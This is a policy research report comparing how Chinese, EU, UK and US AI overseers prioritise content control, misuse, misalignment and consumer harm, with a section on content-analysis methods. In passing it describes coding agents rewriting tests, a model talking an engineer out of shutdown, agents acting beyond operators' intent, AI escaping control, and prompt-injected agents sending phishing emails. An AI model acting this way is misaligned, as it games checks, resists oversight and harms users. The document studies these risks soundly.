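# Which AI risks government bodies prioritise in China, the EU, the UK and the US, and whether their ministries explain it

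## The bodies, their parent ministries and the kinds of risk compared

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to oversee the most capable AI systems. Some of these bodies write technical standards, some test models before companies release them, and the European one enforces a law. This report calls all of them overseers, including those that cannot compel anyone. Their frameworks, codes of practice, research agendas and test reports differ in which dangers they put first. Chinese documents devote considerable space to what a chatbot may say about politics. American ones report how much a model helps someone trying to make a chemical weapon, and how Chinese models compare with American ones.

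One explanation for the difference, called *ministerial mission*, is that an overseer stresses the risks its parent ministry was already handling. Most overseers sit inside an older ministry with its own dangers to manage. For example, a commerce department deals with foreign competitors, and an internet regulator deals with what people read online. If this explanation is right, a prime minister who decides where to put an AI institute also decides, perhaps without meaning to, which dangers the state will look for and which it will notice late.

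Politicians have organised government as if it matters where a body sits. The UK created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the aim was to bring technology to the Cabinet table without passing it through the priorities of a business, education or culture ministry. Prime Minister Andy Burnham scrapped the department in July 2026, reasoning that technology is not a separate sector and belongs inside the other ministries. Neither decision is evidence that an AI overseer's place in government changes what it studies. That evidence would have to come from the overseers' outputs, which could also have other explanations: governments copy each other, consult the same experts, change leaders, and react to what new models can do.

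### Four overseers and the ministries above them

| Body | Parent, late 2026 | Legal powers | Typical output | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 (China) | Formally the national standards administration; the Cyberspace Administration of China guides its AI work | None of its own, though regulators can make its standards binding | Frameworks, technical standards | Chinese developers and ministries |
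| EU AI Office | European Commission, digital directorate | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can fine | Codes of practice, guidelines | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Cabinet Office; DSIT until July 2026 | None; companies give access voluntarily | Research, model tests | Ministers, allied governments, AI companies |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None; voluntary agreements | Model evaluations, draft guidelines | AI companies, federal agencies |

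Only the European row is simple. The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which also handles telecoms and online platforms. The office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request documents, evaluate these models and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

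TC260 is a committee that drafts Chinese standards on cybersecurity, data and AI. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over online services, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator. The CAC also guided the work on the 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the official announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting, and the result was released as a TC260 technical document. The CAC is therefore the relevant parent body for the ministerial mission explanation.

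The framework is not binding, but it may matter more than comparable guidance elsewhere, because Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn it into binding standards much faster than the US would. Four months after the first version, TC260 had published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has just moved to a new parent ministry. When Burnham broke up DSIT, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Ball places it more precisely in a new unit around the prime minister, which takes in core Cabinet Office functions. By October the Cabinet Office and AISI were issuing joint press releases. AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on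 30 November, on a web page whose footer still places the institute in DSIT. The footer seems to be out of date, rather than a sign that the transfer has stalled.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot order a company to do anything, but according to a description it published before the move, it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release.

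The American body has changed its name twice but remained within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published work. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) still placed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

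Who directs the centre is less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report of a plan to have three senior CAISSI officials answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the adviser and the director to co-manage the centre. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said in November that the White House arrangement was informal and that the centre remained in Commerce. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill that would set the centre's position in law.

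The centre's powers depend on developers' consent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its release. The wider federal testing framework is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

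This secrecy is a problem for any comparison that relies on documents. ABC News carried the claims that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped. The first claim seems too sweeping, because NIST's list of the centre's work includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. Still, tests of American models that nobody outside government can read may well have a different emphasis from the reports NIST posts.

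### Four kinds of risk

*Content control* means restricting what an AI system may say, above all on political, social or moral grounds. An overseer with this concern sees the danger in the words themselves, such as a chatbot's forbidden account of a political event. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also examines political content. It reports that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. Measuring a model's political output is very different from banning an answer, but in both cases the output itself is treated as the hazard.

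*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to do harm. DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, is an example of how an overseer looks for it. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, and it measures "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale ran about 30 models on it, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose to start with chemistry, so the choice partly reflects official priorities and not only the company's expertise.

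*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims, or behaving in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. A more serious case is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

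*Consumer harm* is injury to a product's ordinary users through deception, unfair treatment, loss of privacy or emotional dependence. Someone who gives up friends for a companion chatbot has suffered consumer harm even if the chatbot worked as its maker intended. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 Chinese framework also includes emotional dependence, so the concern is not only Western.

These four definitions use different criteria. Misuse and misalignment are defined by cause, either a person who meant harm or a system that did something nobody wanted. Consumer harm is defined by who gets hurt, and content control by what a model outputs. One event can therefore fall under two headings, and two cases suggest that this will happen often.

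A chatbot that manipulates its users can count as misuse, consumer harm or misalignment. AISI includes manipulation in two of its research areas. "Autonomy" covers whether systems can manipulate humans to evade attempts to control them, and "Human Influence" covers whether people's views and independence are at risk. If a foreign agency sets the chatbot to shift votes, that is misuse. If a company tunes it to flatter lonely customers into paying for another month, that is consumer harm, since the manipulation is deliberate but the aim is revenue. If the model talks an engineer out of switching it off, that is misalignment. The easiest case to imagine is harder to classify. When training on users' approval produces a chatbot that harms users by flattering them, though nobody intended it to, the cause is misalignment but the victims are consumers.

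When an AI system that flatters its users could fit two kinds of risk, the best way to classify it is by the remedy the document proposes. The system counts as misaligned if the remedy is better training or human override, and as a bad product if the remedy is warnings, age limits or refunds. A document that proposes both kinds of remedy should count under both. The coding method covers how to weigh such overlaps.

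The second case, an agent that attacks a computer nobody told it to attack, is no longer hypothetical. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, covers several incidents from that summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. In each, an operator set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days, and the agent alone decided how to do it.

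An intrusion of this kind counts as misalignment if no person wanted it, even though it looks like a cyberattack. This needs checking, because an attacker can plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The intrusion is then misuse, even if the agent's operator is innocent, because a person intended the harm. CAISI tested this kind of attack on agents running DeepSeek models, and hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details in a simulated environment.

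Governments also do not separate loss of control from misuse. The Cabinet Office plans to look at loss of control through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Counting the word "cyber" in British documents would therefore misclassify part of this work as misuse.

In Chinese documents, the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and only context shows whether it refers to protection against accidents or against enemies. Geopolitechs prints Chinese titles beside English ones, and the same two characters appear in the "AI Safety Governance Framework" and in the "Cybersecurity Awareness Week" at which the CAC released it. In English the choice of word can be political. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers presented the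 new name as a turn towards crime and national security. That change would disappear in a Chinese translation that used *anquan* for both names. Chinese officials also use the word for political security, meaning the Communist Party's hold on power, so it covers content control too. "Safety" in the official English version of a Chinese text is therefore weak evidence of concern with accidents or misalignment. The specific dangers and remedies the text describes are better evidence.

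### What each ministry should lead one to expect

It is too easy to explain a body's priorities by its parent ministry's mission, because ministries have many duties and someone who has read the body's work can nearly always find one that fits. To test the explanation, one therefore has to predict each body's priorities from its ministry's mission before reading the body's work.

If the ministerial explanation is right, TC260, which the CAC oversees, should give content control the highest priority, followed closely by data and network security, with weapons misuse and misalignment far lower. Obligations or tests for weapons misuse or loss of control as heavy as those for political content would count against the explanation. A few paragraphs on those dangers would not be enough. Sheehan and Singer found new material on both in the 2025 framework, among nearly thirty risks, and still thought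 content was unlikely to lose its top priority. They also remark that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control. That is a fair reading of Chinese politics, but defenders of the ministerial explanation should not use it to explain away contrary evidence, because the same reasoning would make any risk the CAC's business.

The AI Office's parent directorate oversees the EU's digital market and enforces rules for online platforms. If ministries explain priorities, the office should focus mainly on consumer harm (deception, unfair treatment and injury to users). A code of practice whose most demanding duties concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would clearly contradict that prediction. However, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with "systemic risk", large-scale harm specific to such models. If the office is following the statute,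 its priorities come from the legislators who wrote it, not from the directorate.

Commerce promotes American industry and controls exports, so its centre would be expected to compare American products with foreign ones and push for standards that suit American companies. Much of the official mandate fits that expectation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems, resisting burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks. However, the same page makes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons the focus of the centre's national-security evaluations. These are not routine subjects for a trade ministry, and Commerce's role in export control only weakly explains their inclusion. Change over time is a harder test of whether the ministry explains the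 centre's priorities. If they changed sharply when the centre became CAISI in June 2025, the ministry cannot be the reason, because the centre was part of Commerce both before and after.

Priorities are hardest to predict for a body under a science ministry. DSIT funded research and promoted technology, and it shared oversight of Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, with the culture department. This suggests that AISI would focus on open scientific questions, including alignment, and give some attention to online harm. If it put cyberattacks and weapons first, that would count against the ministry explanation, because those are the usual concerns of police and intelligence agencies. If it paid little attention to consumer harm, the result would be harder to interpret, because another part of government may have that job, as the culture department now does for online safety.

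AISI's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office would have been the clearest available test of whether a parent ministry shapes a body's priorities if it had not come in the same summer as the agent incidents and a new prime minister. The Cabinet Office coordinates government, so its influence should shift AISI towards emergency planning and protecting public services, and the October press release has plenty of both. But either of the other events could have produced the same press release with AISI still in DSIT.

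## How to measure which risks a document stresses

The judgement that a British press release has "plenty of" emergency planning is an impression. A reader who expected the Cabinet Office to change AISI's work would probably find more emergency planning in it than a reader who did not. Researchers usually limit this problem with content analysis, which turns documents into counts using rules that a second person can apply without knowing what the first one found.

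### From documents to counts

Researchers first choose documents by a rule fixed in advance, which stops them from picking the reports that suit their argument. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for every report by a US state's AI committee. They combined three sets of keywords into 64 search queries, ran these for each state until one led to a committee, and checked the top ten results by hand. They found committees in 31 states and published reports in 18.

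The researcher then divides the documents into passages, which may be sentences, paragraphs or numbered items, and this choice affects the result. One sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) names false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement, and lists what they threaten, including people's lives and "ideological security". If each passage could have only one label, the count would omit most of what that sentence lists.

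The labels come from a codebook, which lists the categories with definitions and rules for borderline cases. One such rule is to label passages about flattering chatbots by the remedy they propose, which can give a passage two labels. The passage should then count fully under each label, even though the shares can add up to more than 100%. Counting it as half under each would make a document look less concerned with each risk just because it discussed them together.

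Two coders then label the same passages separately and compare results. The percentage on which they agree is misleading by itself, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

In an invented example, two coders read 100 passages and each labels half of them "misuse". If they were guessing, both would choose "misuse" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would reject it another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80 passages, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

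Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a study of software projects, reports 95% agreement on one item but a kappa of only 0.487. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 90% agreement, because nearly every case fell into the same category. Loss of control is probably a rare category in most government documents. If three passages in a hundred concern it and one coder misses them all, that coder still agrees with a careful colleague on 97 passages, but kappa is zero.

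If kappa is low, the coders usually discuss their disagreements, tighten the definitions and start again. Counting is worthwhile only once kappa is high enough. A high kappa shows that the coders were consistent, but they may still be wrong, for example if both code every mention of "cyber" as misuse.

### A shared codebook and a shared archive

Many researchers borrow a codebook instead of writing one. The best-known source is the AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers first released as *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026). Its causal taxonomy groups risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. Its domain taxonomy groups them by the kind of harm.

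The domain taxonomy is the one that studies of government documents mostly use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines its seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains. Misuse corresponds fairly well to domain 4, and misalignment to subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Consumer harm is spread across several domains, with unfair treatment in domain 1, privacy in domain 2, fraud in domain 4 and emotional dependence in domain 5. Calculating a total for consumer harm means combining these categories and counting each document only once.

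The documents often come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues present it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* as shared infrastructure for studying AI laws, standards and norms. AGORA belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Annotators decide whether a document is within AGORA's scope and tag it for risk factors, harms and governance strategies. ETO's *Documentation* warns that the collection leans towards recent US law and that annotators' judgements may be inconsistent. AGORA's entry for the first Chinese framework has ten risk tags, none of which a second editor has checked yet.

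The AI Governance Mapping Project combines the two resources by using a language model to score each AGORA document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 MIT subdomains. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. A 3, "good coverage", requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current *MIT AI Governance Map* covers over 1,000 documents, from a snapshot taken on 23 March 2026.

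CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but weak evidence that a thousand classifications are accurate. The project's staff make spot-checks, and a systematic validation study is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has already found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it only contains governance language.

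Other researchers have had worse results using models as coders. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated the relevance of 280 papers and reached a kappa of 0.310, which indicates only fair agreement. Kappa between a person and a model ranged from −0.008 to 0.172. Whether a paper is relevant is a vaguer question than whether a law mentions privacy, so the mapping project may well do better, but a model's reliability has to be checked on the specific task it is used for.

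### Four studies and what they can support

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied the mapping project's scores to 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. It measured *breadth*, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and *depth*, the share of documents mentioning the risk that give it good coverage. The table shows the subdomains closest to the four kinds of risk, plus attacks on AI systems, the most mentioned risk.

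| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | With good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 | 39% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
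| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |

Breadth and depth give quite different rankings. Among these seven, security flaws rank first in breadth and last in depth. Toxic content and misaligned AI tie in breadth at 38 documents each, but toxic content has the greatest depth of all 24 subdomains. With so few documents, rescoring a handful would change that result, and the paper advises caution about the depth of rarely mentioned risks.

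Hung and colleagues then compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk. The experts gave finance the highest rating, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet for every risk domain, fewer than 30% of the documents that cover it mention finance. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so laws outside it may still regulate AI in banks.

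The second most mentioned risk, at 267 documents, is "governance failure", meaning that rules and oversight do not keep up with AI. However, an older dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, has a note that the language model understood this category too poorly for the result to be used. Under the scoring rules, the model is instructed not to count mere descriptions of governance structures, but it is hard to know how well that works. An appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, probably by mistake.

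The study is more limited as evidence about individual ministries, because it covers the whole federal government, counts bills that never passed alongside laws, and gives a narrow amendment the same weight as a major executive order. It is good evidence of what American officials and legislators write about, but it can't show what the Commerce Department's AI centre stresses unless someone separates that centre's documents from the rest.

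Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used human coders for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original, including company papers, and extracted 430 passages. They adapted AGORA's codebook and judged whether the two countries' understanding of each risk overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly. Two authors categorised each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team reported no kappa.

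They found strong overlap between the two countries' documents on transparency to users and on reliability, and at least moderate overlap on every other risk except privacy. Overlap was moderate on "dangerous capabilities", which include help with weapons and escape from human control. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the American ones did so more often. Concern about AI evading human control was also far more common in the American documents.

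The study uses documents collected in April 2024, so it predates every version of the Chinese framework. Much of its US material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Its finding of broad agreement therefore describes an earlier period. The finding also depends on which risks the codebook included, which matters a great deal for China.

The earlier *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024) by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, usually called AIR 2024, extracted 314 risk categories from eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and from sixteen company policies. It arranges them in four levels, with system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks at the top. Siddiqui and colleagues built on its way of sorting documents. AIR 2024 is now mainly of historical interest because most of the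 outputs compared here came later, but it fits Chinese rules better than many later codebooks because it has a top-level category for content. The number of categories is a poor measure of emphasis, since a risk that AIR 2024 divides into twenty categories looks more important than one it leaves whole.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence policy frameworks in China, the European Union and the United States*, ran a topic model on 139 policies instead of using a codebook of risks. A topic model is a statistical procedure that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The researcher then reads the groups and names them. This avoids forcing one country's categories on another, and it can reveal a theme that nobody thought to look for. But the model groups words by how they occur together, not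 by risk. It may well put a plan to subsidise security companies in the same topic as a warning about data leaks, because the two share much of their vocabulary. The method suits broad questions about what policies discuss, but it is a weak guide to which danger an overseer would tackle first.

### Counting pages, duties and tests

The quickest way to measure the space a document gives each type of risk is to compare starting pages in its table of contents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into "inherent" risks in the technology, "application" risks from its use, and "secondary" risks to society and human control. In the Chinese text, these groups begin on pages 3, 6 and 12, and the next chapter begins on page 14, so the groups take up 3, 6 and 2 pages. The same method works for the English text in the same file and for the chapter on technical countermeasures.

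| Risk group | Risks, Chinese | Risks, English | Countermeasures, Chinese | Countermeasures, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 3 pages (27%) | 6 pages (32%) | 2 pages (33%) | 4 pages (33%) |
| Application | 6 pages (55%) | 10 pages (53%) | 3 pages (50%) | 5 pages (42%) |
| Secondary | 2 pages (18%) | 3 pages (16%) | 1 page (17%) | 3 pages (25%) |

The order is the same in all four columns, so it is more reliable than the percentages. A section can begin anywhere on a page, so the "two pages" on secondary risks in the Chinese text could be barely more than one or nearly three. The calculation also leaves out a nine-page appendix on AI agents. Counting it as application risk, where the framework's main text puts agents, raises that group's share in the Chinese text from 55% to 75%.

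More seriously, the three groups do not correspond to the four kinds of risk. The scheme classes models that deceive their testers as an inherent risk, agents that launch cyberattacks unprompted as an application risk, and AI escaping human control as a secondary risk. Misalignment is therefore spread over all three groups. Its share cannot be calculated from the contents page, so someone has to code the passages.

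Even with perfect coding, researchers would have to choose between counting how often a document mentions a risk and measuring how much space it gives that risk. Mentions are weak evidence of priority, because a committee can add a risk to a list to satisfy one member. Space is a little better, but a new danger needs more explanation than a familiar one, whatever its importance. Privacy may take a single line because a whole statute already covers it.

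Binding duties are better evidence, because companies must spend money to comply and regulators must work to enforce them, but they are scarce. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on each of several risks, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enforceable provisions. Only 2% of the scores are 3, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Ranking overseers by duties would thus mostly show which of them have legal powers, and AISI would score zero on every risk, whatever its priorities.

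The tests a body has run show where its staff spend their time, and they are probably the best single measure for AISI and the American centre. But some risks are easier to test than others. A tester can put 600 chemistry questions to a model in an afternoon, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would resist control in real use. A body could therefore worry most about loss of control and still publish more chemistry results.

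It is therefore fairer to rank the risks within each body and then compare the rankings than to combine everything into one score. Each ranking should use the most demanding kind of commitment the body can make: duties for the AI Office, tests for AISI and CAISI, and, for TC260, standards that regulators can make binding. If a risk is mentioned often but ranks low by commitment, the commitment ranking should usually prevail.

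### Where the counts go wrong

Translation can mislead even within one document. *Anquan* has two meanings, and the English contents page of Framework 3.0 also translates one Chinese word, *yansheng* (衍生), as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. A keyword search for "derivative safety risks" would therefore find the countermeasures heading but miss the risks heading. Reading the original avoids this problem, but few teams can read every country's documents in the original language.

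The type of document matters at least as much. Research agendas collect unsolved problems, which favours misalignment, while regulations favour risks that an inspector can check. Comparing a British research agenda with a Chinese content rule would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two governments, and some of the difference that seemed to come from a ministry's influence would come from the type of document. In the comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages but 57 of the 241 Chinese ones, while Chinese company papers supplied 115, so some of the contrast they found may be between officials and companies.

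Unpublished documents bias the count in a more predictable direction. Hung and colleagues note that AGORA may lack classified documents on national security, and the White House has not published its framework for testing models. Withheld documents are likely to concern weapons and cyberattacks more than privacy notices. Counts of public American documents therefore probably understate the attention to misuse, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

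The most important bias for China comes from the codebooks. The MIT taxonomy has no category for a state's wish to control political speech. A coder might count a Chinese ban on subversive answers as protection against toxic content (subdomain 1.2), which includes pornography and "inflammatory political speech". But subdomain 4.1 lists automated censorship among the harms that malicious actors cause, so the coder could instead count the ban as an example of that harm. A coder who thought neither subdomain fit might leave the ban out.

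Siddiqui and colleagues coded eight risks, which did not include political content, so the broad overlap they found between the two countries applies only to those eight. In their recommendations, they note that Chinese tests focus more on politically sensitive content than on capabilities relevant to national security. This is arguably the largest difference between the two countries, but their table of overlapping risks has no row for political content.

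A separate code for content control would fix most of this but would not settle every case. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, tested models for information on hazardous chemicals and filed the results under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. An American coder would call the same test a check for misuse. Coders should record both the institute's own heading, which shows how Chinese officials understand the danger, and the common code, which makes the test comparable with an American one.

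## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

The risks in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework need the same double labelling, because its drafters sort them by where they arise rather than by what goes wrong. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, so comparing the versions shows which risks Chinese officials added, when they added them, and how they reworded the old ones.

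### Who drafted the three versions

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Drafters named in public | TC260 | CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, with AI institutions | Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, among others |
| Groups of risks | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
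| AI escaping human control | A risk for the future | Could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI already shows signs of accelerating itself |

The CAC guided the first version, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and it also guided the two later ones. The drafting bodies changed, however. In the official announcement of version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC named a research academy and its own data and technology centre, but not CNCERT/CC, which had led the work on version 2.0. The list is open-ended, so CNCERT/CC may still have contributed, and the announcement gives no reason for the change.

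The change of lead may not matter much. Sheehan and Singer place CNCERT/CC under the CAC as well, so the work stayed with the same regulator. Version 3.0 also has more about cyberattacks, whereas one would expect less after the emergency responders gave up the lead if the drafters' own specialism had shaped the text.

None of the versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee companies (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

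### Inherent, application and derivative risks

Inherent risks cover flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks cover careless or malicious use and systems that go wrong in use. Derivative (or "secondary") risks include effects on society, the environment, culture, ethics and human control.

The derivative group is newer than the other two. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two groups. The last risk is AI becoming uncontrollable, which appears under "ethical risks" in the application group. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, the 2025 version added the derivative group for job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and ethical problems such as amplified bias.

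Misuse fits the scheme best of the four kinds of risk this report compares. Version 1.0 lists cyberattacks, help with crime, and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among its application risks. It classes attacks on a model itself, such as poisoning its training data, as inherent risks because they exploit weaknesses in the technology. It divides content control similarly, treating unsuitable training data as an inherent risk and harmful output as an application risk.

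The framework has no separate heading for consumer harm. In version 3.0, TC260 classes false statements about a person as an inherent risk and emotional dependence on a companion robot as an application risk. It lists misalignment in all three risk groups.

This arrangement makes the framework awkward to compare with foreign documents, but it is probably practical for a standards committee. Developers can fix flaws in a model and the companies that deploy it can restrict its use, while unemployment is largely a problem for government.

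Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both include the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. This item belongs to none of the four kinds. TC260 files it under inherent risks, although a foreign government's trade policy is not a flaw in a model. An internet regulator's mission does not obviously explain its inclusion. It seems more like a concern of an industry ministry, or of a government under American chip controls.

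### What version 2.0 added

Several of the best-known additions in version 2.0 already existed in 1.0 in a shorter form.

Version 1.0 of the framework already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless count CBRN misuse among the risks that show how far the framework had evolved by 2025. Version 2.0 added an explanation of how that misuse might happen. It describes "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to such weapons and mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents while it composes an answer. Extremists could reach dangerous knowledge that way even if the model had never learned it in training.

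The treatment of open-weight models changed more. Version 1.0 had one item on security flaws that spread when developers build new products on an existing model, and elsewhere it recommended open-source release to protect China's supply of AI technology. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It covered defects that pass from a base model to everything built on it, and warned that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It raised these risks even though Chinese companies were by then publishing many open-weight models and the government generally supported them.

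Version 1.0 addressed work only in a vague line about AI "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Version 2.0, published a year later, said that the value of labour was diminishing and demand for traditional labour was falling significantly. It also warned that people who rely on AI could lose the capacity to learn and do research independently.

Version 2.0 also introduced a method for grading risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. The level is meant to determine how strong the safety measures should be. A chatbot that answers questions about one shop's opening hours would presumably rank low, and an autonomous system that runs a power grid would rank high. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and bureaucratic. Still, only ten days after the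 release, TC260 asked for organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

Version 2.0 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Version 1.0 had said that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 said that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could come first. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose".

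Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in his own commentary that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy considerations. Version 1.0 had already done so, though only in a single sentence at the end of its list of risks. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles and put it first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI.

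### What version 3.0 added

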